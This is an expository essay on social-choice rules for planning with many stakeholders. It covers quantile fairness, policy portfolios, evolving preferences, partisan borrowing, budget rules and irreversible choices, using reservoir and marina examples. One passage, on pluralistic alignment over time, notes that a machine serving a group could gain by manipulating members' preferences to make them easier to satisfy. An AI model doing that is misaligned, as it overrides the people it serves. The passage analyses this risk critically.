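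With approval voting, each stakeholder approves the policies they prefer to at least a given share of all policies, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If this threshold is 60%, both groups approve any chance of release between 48% and 60%. If it is 90%, no policy satisfies both groups. The threshold also affects how hard it is to compute the winner. When it is at most about 37%, there is always a policy that everyone approves, and that policy is easy to find. Above 87.5%, finding the winner is NP-hard. If people approve only their best policies, it is hard even to find a policy that comes close to the maximum number of approvals.

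The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, protects groups according to their size. A group with 40% of the stakeholders can veto 40% of the policies. More exactly, it can block a policy if all its members prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than 60% of the total volume of policies. At least one policy always survives all vetoes. To find one, the decision-maker lets each stakeholder in turn delete an equal share of the policies, starting with those they like least. At the reservoir, each group has half the veto power, so any chance of release between about 43% and 69% survives. But in a society of 100 people, a person whose views nobody else shares can veto only 1% of the policies.

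Quantile fairness ranks a policy for each stakeholder separately, by the percentage of all policies that it is at least as good as for that stakeholder. It selects the policy whose lowest percentage across stakeholders is as high as possible. In the example, that policy gives a 52% chance of release. However many stakeholders there are, some policy is always at least as good for each of them as about 37% of all policies.

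This guarantee comes from a theorem in geometry. If a flat cut passes through the centre of gravity of a polytope, each side contains at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. For every stakeholder, the policies exactly as good as the one at the centre of gravity form such a cut, so that policy meets the guarantee. No higher figure holds in every case, because many stakeholders may each want a different action that nobody else likes.

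The centre of gravity does not depend on stakeholders' preferences, so it is only a fallback. To find the best policy, the decision-maker guesses a percentage, works out what reward each stakeholder needs to reach it, and checks whether any policy gives everyone their required reward. If one does, the decision-maker raises the guess; otherwise, they lower it. The search is fast once the volumes are known, and good methods exist for estimating them. But the rule does not account for how many people hold each preference, so it gives the same 52% chance of release for 99 farmers and one fisher as for one of each.

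Alamdari and colleagues expect that people could still gain by misreporting their preferences. They think this would be hard if the decision-maker learned preferences from behaviour, because people would have to act in ways that led it to infer the false preferences that would benefit them.

### A test with five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector who oversees five warehouses but can visit at most one at a time. An unvisited warehouse may become risky and then have an incident. Stakeholders care about different warehouses, and the researchers scaled their losses randomly. They scored each stakeholder's results from 0 for that stakeholder's worst policy to 1 for their best, and averaged over ten simulated cases. The Gini index is 0 when everyone does equally well. The Nash figure is the geometric mean of the results, so higher is better.

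| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash, 10 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, 80% threshold | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, 90% threshold | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

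When five stakeholders each cared about one warehouse, the rule with the highest sum almost ignored one stakeholder, while the Borda count and quantile fairness treated all five nearly alike. When ten stakeholders each cared about a random set of warehouses, quantile fairness gave the most equal results, but the Borda count had slightly higher Nash welfare.

The comparison puts the sum and the minimum at a disadvantage, because these rules used the random scales while the researchers judged the results on a common scale from 0 to 1. The test shows how much harm arbitrary scales can do, but voting might not beat a sum if the council first put everyone on the common scale.

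The voting rules took less than ten minutes to run on this problem, which had 243 states and up to ten stakeholders. Estimating the volumes from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours. Alamdari and colleagues say that problems that go beyond thousands of stakeholders, states or actions will need better methods.

### Does the number of policies mean anything?

Measuring policies by volume avoids comparing one person's gains with another's, but volume depends on how someone describes the problem. Suppose a rower and an angler share the Saturdays, and the two actions are rowing and fishing. Quantile fairness gives each half the Saturdays.

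Now suppose the council lists "row clockwise" and "row anticlockwise" as separate actions, although nobody cares about the direction. The line of policies becomes a triangle with rowing at two of its three corners, and policies with more rowing than fishing fill three quarters of its area. A policy with equal amounts of each is now better for the angler than 75% of all policies, but better for the rower than only 25%. To make the two percentages equal, quantile fairness cuts fishing to 29% of Saturdays. If the council lists ten kinds of rowing, fishing falls to 7%.

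The council can prevent this by merging actions that nobody distinguishes. But if the rower very slightly prefers the clockwise route, the two actions are no longer identical, and somebody has to decide whether the difference is large enough to count. The ranks also depend on the choice of coordinates. If the council measured policies by the probability of each action instead of the time spent on it, many policies at the reservoir would rank differently.

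This is a serious weakness when a stakeholder can influence the list of actions, but it matters less when the equipment determines the list, as with a dam whose only gate is either open or shut. Scoring each person's preferences from 0 to 1 raised a similar problem, because adding a policy that nobody wanted could change the winner. Counting by volume is therefore not a neutral way to avoid interpersonal comparisons, and the council would have to agree on the description before knowing whom each version favoured.

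### Offering a few policies instead of one

Instead of choosing one formula and one policy, a decision-maker can prepare a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a good one for every formula people might reasonably want. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* does this for a family of formulas called p-means:

(average of uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the utility of stakeholder i. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, lower utilities count for more. When p is 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way as the Nash product, and at minus infinity it gives the lowest utility.

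Suppose three farmers and two fishers must choose one of the three simple policies for the reservoir. Storing every year gives each farmer 3 a year and each fisher 6, for an average of 4.2. Releasing when full and storing when low gives each farmer 6.9 and each fisher 1, which raises the average to 4.5 but lowers the minimum from 3 to 1. Storing is therefore the best policy under the minimum, and it is within 8% of the best under the average and every value of p in between. If the council accepts a loss of up to 10%, the portfolio needs only this policy. If it accepts only 5%, the portfolio needs both policies.

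In general, the method starts near the minimum and finds the best policy there. It keeps that policy until the loss becomes unacceptable, then adds a new one. If all rewards are positive, the number of policies needed has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders. Reducing the accepted loss from 10% to 5% roughly doubles the limit.

One test involved a health programme that could contact only a few members at a time. For every p, at least one of three policies reached at least 60% of the best possible value. That is a loose guarantee, but the staff could see how each policy would affect people of different ages and levels of education, and those effects are easier to discuss than a value of p.

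Other researchers have built portfolios for different families of formulas. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) covers formulas that range from the sum of several groups' costs to the largest single group's cost. The number of solutions needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of groups. In an application to medical care, each solution added ten facilities and greatly reduced the number of areas with poor access, but different solutions helped different places. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small set of language-model policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every weighting of several objectives.

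Another way to build a portfolio is to start from people's preferences instead of formulas. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people largely agree on what values such as safety or comfort mean but disagree about how important each is. In their method, people compare pairs of action sequences, both on each value and overall. The program then groups people with similar priorities and learns a policy for each group. As it learns, it collects more comparisons of the behaviour its current policies produce.

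The researchers tested the program on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 people had five different sets of priorities about following professional practice and saving lives at all costs. The program found four or five groups and correctly predicted 97% of new comparisons, while an existing method predicted 92%. In a driving task, it sorted 28 people with 14 sets of priorities into four to six groups and predicted 91%. This suggests that a few groups can represent many views fairly well on average, though the average can hide a minority that fits badly into its group. The assumption of shared meanings is also strong, since farmers and fishers, for example, may both value "a healthy river" but disagree about what it is.

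A separate policy for each group works if each group can have its own machine or service, but the valley has only one reservoir. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could choose from a set of policies by consultation or a vote. They warn that this takes time and is subject to the known limits of voting, and that most current methods for finding such sets are efficient only when there are few objectives. Whoever prepares the set also decides what people can vote on. If the farmer, the family and the hotel owner choose among "release", "switch" and "store" by majority vote, they will get the same cycle as before.

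## Changing preferences, changing majorities and irreversible choices

A policy the council adopts today will operate in a society that keeps changing. Some anglers will take up rowing, and a different party may win the next election. If the council builds a marina over the fish's spawning ground, nobody will be able to restore it. The planning methods discussed so far mostly treat people's preferences as fixed and assume that whoever chooses a policy will also carry it out.

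### Preferences as part of the state

*Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. The paper's main example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group. When MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' views about what to do next usually change, so each choice of cause affects the preferences that the next choice should reflect.

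One model of changing preferences is a Markov decision process whose state is the preference profile, the list of everyone's current rankings. The actions are the options on the ballot. The probabilities of each person's next ranking depend on their current ranking and the option just chosen. A policy that ignores history picks one winner for every possible profile, as a voting rule does. The decision-maker can therefore require the policy to meet the usual conditions on voting rules, such as the Pareto principle.

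Within those conditions, the decision-maker maximises a discounted total of rewards, which need not measure anybody's welfare. In one of Parkes and Procaccia's examples, it receives a reward of 1 whenever the organisers' favourite option wins. In another, it receives 1 whenever it picks an option that beats every other option in a majority vote, because a campaign is stronger when members are united.

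Ten people can rank three options in about 60 million combinations. To shorten the calculation, Parkes and Procaccia sort people into types whose preferences change in the same way, and count only how many people of each type hold each ranking. If all ten people are of one type, 3,003 combinations remain. With a fixed number of options and types, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the number of people. Parkes and Procaccia prove this for policies that must meet conditions on each combination separately, such as the Pareto principle, and for two conditions on the policy as a whole, that every option wins in some combination and that nobody is a dictator.

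These conditions give less protection when preferences can change. The farmer's, the family's and the hotel owner's rankings formed a cycle, so no policy beat both of the others. A rule that the majority's favourite must win would leave the council free to choose any of the three policies. If the organisers wanted water stored, they could pick whichever policy was most likely to convert people to storing. Once two of the three people ranked storing first, the council would have to store under the rule.

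The ban on dictators is weaker still, because it also covers profiles that will never occur. Parkes and Procaccia note that a policy can satisfy the ban even if it picks the same person's favourite in every profile the society can reach.

Their model also takes the probabilities of change as given. It assumes that, once the council has chosen, each person's ranking changes independently, so neighbours can't persuade one another. Parkes and Procaccia suggest estimating the probabilities with machine learning or marketing research, and they argue that even sorting people roughly into types would improve on current practice.

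### When everyone prefers the other option today

In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) use utilities instead of rankings and place the conditions on the rewards. Within any profile, the rewards must obey the Pareto principle and Arrow's independence condition, restated for utilities, and must not depend on who has which utilities. The comparison of two options must also stay the same if we add a constant to one person's utilities or multiply everyone's by the same positive number. They prove that the rewards must then rank the options in each profile by the sum of utilities.

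They then treat the reward as an increasing function of that sum, and define the best policy as the one with the highest expected discounted total of such rewards. But the conditions don't imply this, because they only constrain how options compare within a single profile, while a long-run plan adds up rewards from different profiles. Suppose the council added a bonus of 100 to every option's reward whenever all its stakeholders liked rowing best. The ranking of options in each profile would stay the same, so the rewards would still meet every condition, but the best long-run policy might then be to get all the stakeholders to like rowing best.

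Even without such a bonus, the best long-run policy can choose an option that everybody currently likes less. Suppose every user of a lake gets 5 a year from motorboats and 3 from a nature reserve, but would get 8 a year from the reserve after living with it for a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, allowing motorboats every year is worth 50 to each user, and keeping the reserve every year is worth 3 + 0.9 × 80 = 75.

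Kulkarni and Neth accept this kind of choice. Parkes and Procaccia think an organisation should never choose an option when all its members prefer another, and expect that MoveOn's members would be outraged.

Kulkarni and Neth's case is strong when people themselves want the later benefit. Patient farmers, for example, want the council to store water when the reservoir is low, even though releasing it would give them more this year. If they voted on whole policies instead of this year's action, they would vote to store the water.

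The lake case is different because the state in Kulkarni and Neth's model consists only of preferences, so every later gain comes from a change in what people want. The reserve is worth 3 a year, or 30 in total, by the users' present tastes, and they would all vote against it. The figure of 75 depends on the tastes they would acquire if the council overruled them.

### Making people easier to please

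*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* points out that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a machine that serves a group an incentive to manipulate its members. This incentive can be large. In the example of the reservoir's rowers and anglers, a proportional plan gives the five users 13 good days out of a possible 25 over five Saturdays. If both anglers took up rowing, rowing every week would give 25 good days and pass every test of proportionality.

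The share of good days would also reach 100% if the anglers gave up and moved away. The council may gradually drive them out without anyone deciding to, if it adjusts its policy each year to whatever raised satisfaction the year before.

One response is to fix in advance whose preferences count, and when. The simplest standard is to count what people want now. In the lake example, this favours motorboats by 50 to 30, and the council can't raise its score by changing anybody's mind. But present preferences often come from earlier decisions. If people like motorboats because a previous council built slipways and no footpaths, counting only what they want now lets that council's choices determine this one too. It also ignores people who will later want something else for good reasons of their own.

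A council could instead decide by the preferences people will have later, when they live with the result. But those preferences depend on the choice. If the council creates the reserve, people will later prefer the reserve by 8 to 5. If it allows motorboats, they will later prefer motorboats by 5 to 3. Either choice would have majority support afterward, so this standard gives no reason to pick one over the other.

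The third standard is what people would want if they were well informed, for example after trying both options. It deals with simple mistakes, such as the farmers' false belief that storing rarely refills the reservoir. For tastes, someone has to decide what counts as information, and a decision-maker with that power can get almost any answer. A year at the reserve may teach people what it is like, or it may just get them used to it, and someone who tried the reserve first might reach a different view from someone who tried the boats first.

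No standard is safe by itself, but today's users can agree to let their tastes change. They could vote for a one-year trial of the reserve, which costs each of them 2, and vote again at the end. People often accept such trials, as when they take up an instrument they don't yet enjoy. The vote would still leave out children and newcomers, and a trial is possible only if the council can undo the reserve.

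### A party that may lose office

Even if everyone's preferences stay the same, a different group may make the next decision. Suppose a rowers' party and an anglers' party compete for control of the council, and each values only spending on its own projects. The party in office expects to stay in office next term with probability p.

Write u′(x) for the value to that party of one more unit of spending on its projects when it already spends x. A unit spent now is worth u′(x). A unit saved is worth u′(y) next term if the party is still in office and spending y, and nothing otherwise, because its rivals will spend it on their own projects. The expected value of a unit saved is therefore p × u′(y). The party gains by moving money towards the present until

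u′(x) = p × u′(y)

A party that was sure of staying in office (p = 1) would spend the same amount each term. With a lower p, it would spend more now and save less.

For an invented example, suppose the council has revenue of 100 in each of two terms and can borrow without interest. If the value of spending is its square root, the condition becomes y = p² × x:

| Chance of holding office next term | Spending this term | Spending next term |
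|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 122 | 78 |
| 50% | 160 | 40 |
| 20% | 192 | 8 |

The party in this example doesn't discount the future. It looks impatient only because somebody else may spend what it saves. If it has the same chance p of winning every election, it gives full weight to this term and a weight of p to each later one. This pattern leads to the same reversals as differences in patience.

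Whether a party saves water, like whether it saves money, can depend on its chance of staying in office. Suppose a farmers' party controls the reservoir in the earlier table, the water is low, two years remain, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the party stores the water, the reservoir will be full next year, when the farmers get 10 if they are in office and release, but only 3 if the fishers are in office and store. If it releases the water, the farmers get 4 now, and 4 again next year only if they are still in office. If p is the party's chance of staying in office, storing is worth 2.7 + 6.3p and releasing is worth 4 + 3.6p, so the party stores the water only if p is above about 48%.

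### Borrowing against an opponent

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) puts this reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Two parties each value a different public good and alternate in office at random. They pay for their spending with a tax on wages, which discourages work. No government can control its successor's taxes or spending, but each must repay the debt it inherits.

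In this model, a planner who was sure of staying in office would eventually hold no debt. A party that faces elections borrows, and in the two-period version it borrows more when its chance of re-election is lower. Debt later leads to higher taxes and less public spending. The party cares about the taxes whoever governs, but it cares about the lost spending only if it will be in office to choose what to buy. Borrowing also rises with disagreement between the parties.

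When parties disagree about how much to spend as well as what to buy, a government can borrow to restrain its successor's spending. Alesina and Tabellini open with a newspaper's remark from 1987 that President Reagan secretly loved his deficit because it discouraged new social spending. In *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit*, Persson and Svensson (1989) study a government that wants little public spending and knows its successor will want more. The resulting level of spending lies between what each would choose if it governed throughout. If the conservative government is, in a particular sense, more stubborn than its successor, it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in office, running deficits it would otherwise avoid so that its successor has less to spend.

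### Budget rules that both parties may break

Many countries try to limit government debt with budget rules, but politicians can often override a rule if enough of them agree. Piguillem and Riboni (2018), in *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips*, argue that such a rule can still reduce debt. In their model, the party in office proposes a budget, and the rule applies if the opposition rejects it. A balanced-budget rule would forbid borrowing, and a shutdown rule would forbid any spending that term. The party in office still decides how to divide any spending the rule allows.

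Under a shutdown rule, the opposition has a good reason to refuse consent, because all the money would then be saved and the opposition might be in office next term to spend it. To win its consent, the party in office has to spend something on the opposition's projects too, so each extra unit of borrowing costs more. Both parties also expect to receive a share when they are out of office, so they lose less by saving.

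We can apply Piguillem and Riboni's equations to the council, with even odds at each election and the same split of spending in both terms. The last column shows what each party could expect over two terms before the first election:

| Arrangement | Borrowing in the first term | Opposition's share of spending | Expected value to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 0% | 9.5 |
| Balanced budget, with no exceptions | 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
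| Balanced budget unless both agree | 45 | 1% | 10.8 |
| Shutdown unless both agree | 23 | 9% | 12.5 |
| Equal shares every term | 0 | 50% | 14.1 |

The parties override the rule in both negotiated cases, but each party still does better than with no rule. A rule without exceptions stops the borrowing, but it leaves the loser of each election with nothing. Most of the gain from the shutdown rule comes from sharing, which explains why equal shares do best.

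Piguillem and Riboni find that a shutdown rule reduces debt most when the parties want completely different things. When they partly agree, a balanced-budget rule works better, because the opposition gets something from whatever the government spends. The results also depend on the parties bargaining regularly. If the party in office has to compromise now but expects the next government to rule alone, a budget rule may increase debt. A party with better chances of re-election may borrow more, because an opposition that is unlikely to govern has less to gain from saving and asks for less in return for its consent.

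In Piguillem and Riboni's model, the two sides always reach a deal, so a shutdown never happens and the threat of one does no harm. Real negotiations sometimes fail, and public services then stop for people who had no part in the dispute. Piguillem and Riboni acknowledge that the model leaves out delays and failed bargains. Their result supports letting large majorities override budget rules more strongly than it supports making the penalty for disagreement as harsh as a shutdown.

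### What the debt record shows

Economists need a standard for judging whether governments borrow too much. *The Political Economy of Government Debt* (Alesina and Passalacqua, 2015) starts from Robert Barro's argument that a government should keep tax rates steady, because the damage from a tax rises faster than its rate. Under this argument, debt should grow relative to income during wars and recessions but stay roughly constant on average.

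Government debt rises in wars and recessions, but it has also risen a lot at other times. In many rich countries, debt stopped falling relative to income in the 1970s and then grew for decades in peacetime. Between 1960 and 2011, Italy and Portugal ran a deficit every year, the United States in 92% of years, Britain in 84%, Sweden in 42% and Norway in 4%.

This fits the theory that parties borrow because they may lose office, but other explanations fit too. Alesina and Passalacqua mention one possibility, that governments in the early 1970s did not notice that growth had slowed permanently and kept increasing spending as before. The deficit figures are also not adjusted for recessions. A better test would compare governments that expected to lose the next election with those that expected to win.

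Piguillem and Riboni cite seemingly contrary evidence that coalition governments, which have to share power, tend to have more debt. They reply that these coalitions are often weak and have small majorities, unlike a deal between the two main parties, and that the voting system may explain both the coalitions and the debt. In an older theory by Alesina and Allan Drazen, parties that must compromise each hold out, hoping the other will bear the cost of cutting the deficit. Forcing parties to agree can therefore delay deficit reduction, although it can also bring it about.

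### Should a majority bind its successors?

The best argument for commitment comes from the table of budget rules. Before the first election, when neither party knows who will win, both would choose equal shares over winner-takes-all. After the election, the winner would rather keep everything, so the agreement will last only if it is hard to cancel. Commitment also protects projects that pay off slowly. The American government changed the discount rate for regulations twice in under two years, and nobody can plan a century-long project around a rate that changes so often.

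But binding successors lets a past majority overrule a present one. Piguillem and Riboni model this with mandatory spending, where each budget stays in force until both parties agree to change it, as with Social Security and Medicare in the United States. The party in office then has no reason to borrow, because whatever it spends on its own projects this year continues next year unless it agrees to a change. The debt problem disappears in the model, contrary to the common view that automatic spending makes it worse.

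The drawback is that the party that writes the first budget can take a large share for itself and keep that advantage in later budgets. If the first budget gives the rowers 80 and the anglers 20, the anglers may win every later election and still be unable to change the split without the rowers' consent. Piguillem and Riboni add that automatic spending may be inefficient if the parties' tastes change or the economy suffers a shock. But their paper *Spending-biased legislators* shows that when legislators want to spend now and cut later, disagreement among them can keep policies in place for longer, which weakens the temptation to overspend.

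The better commitments constrain how a successor decides and leave the results open. A rule that the losing party always receives a share of the budget can still work if the parties' preferences change, while a rule that fixes 80 for rowing can't. Letting a broad majority override the rule gives some protection against unforeseen events, but it also lets a minority block an override.

A law that forbids commitments can't keep later governments free to choose. Even a government that can't control its successor's budget can leave that successor with a debt, an empty reservoir or a finished marina.

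### Choices that nobody can undo

Suppose the council must decide whether to build that marina. Building yields 10 in this period and 10 in the next, and permanently destroys the spawning ground. Keeping the spawning ground yields 6 in this period. Its later value is equally likely to be 20 or 4, depending on whether the fish stock recovers. By the next period, the council will know which. There is no discounting.

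| Plan | This period | Next period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preserve for good | 6 | ½ × 20 + ½ × 4 = 12 | 18 |
| Wait, then choose | 6 | ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 | 21 |

If the council compares only the two permanent plans, it builds. But if it waits, it can keep the spawning ground if that turns out to be worth 20 and build if it turns out to be worth 4. The difference of 3 between waiting and preserving permanently is the option value, the benefit of being able to act on what the council learns. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that ignoring this value biases decisions towards irreversible projects.

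Waiting has this advantage only because the council can't undo the marina. If it could remove the marina at no cost, it should build now, collect 10, and restore the spawning ground if that turned out to be worth 20. The total would be 10 + 15 = 25. Waiting is also pointless if the council learns nothing in the meantime.

The case for waiting also depends on q, the chance of a high value. Waiting is worth 16 + 10q, and preserving for good is worth 10 + 16q. Waiting beats building when q is above 40%, but preserving for good beats building only when q is above 62.5%. Between those figures, a council that ignored its ability to learn would build and destroy the spawning ground, even though waiting would be better.

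Option value sometimes favours acting over leaving things as they are. If the dam is cracking, the council may have to repair it soon to keep its choices open.

### Who gains from waiting

A boat owner could object that waiting only looks neutral because the table adds everybody's benefits together. Suppose all the benefits of the marina go to boat owners and all the benefits of the spawning ground go to anglers:

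| Plan | Boat owners | Anglers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait, then choose | 5 | 16 | 21 |

The objection is correct in this case. Waiting raises the total by 1 because the anglers gain 16 and the boat owners lose 15. If the council gave an angler's benefits less than 15/16 of the weight of a boat owner's, building now would have the higher weighted total. The argument from option value therefore requires comparing benefits between people, as any other sum of utilities does.

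If the benefits are in money, the anglers could pay the boat owners between 15 and 16 to accept the delay, and both groups would expect to gain. Without a payment, the anglers have an incentive to keep asking for another study. The council can limit this by setting a date for the decision.

Waiting also assumes that whoever decides later will use the new information for everyone's benefit. If the boat owners' party is in office, it will build regardless of what the survey finds, so waiting yields 6 + 10 = 16. The anglers' party will never build, which gives an average of 18. If each party is equally likely to be in office, waiting is worth only 17, and a council that cares about the total should build now.

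To restore the value of 21, the parties would have to agree today on a test. For example, they could commit the next council to build the marina unless the fish stock has passed a set level by a set date. Both sides would then want to influence the fish count, so someone neither party controls should do it.
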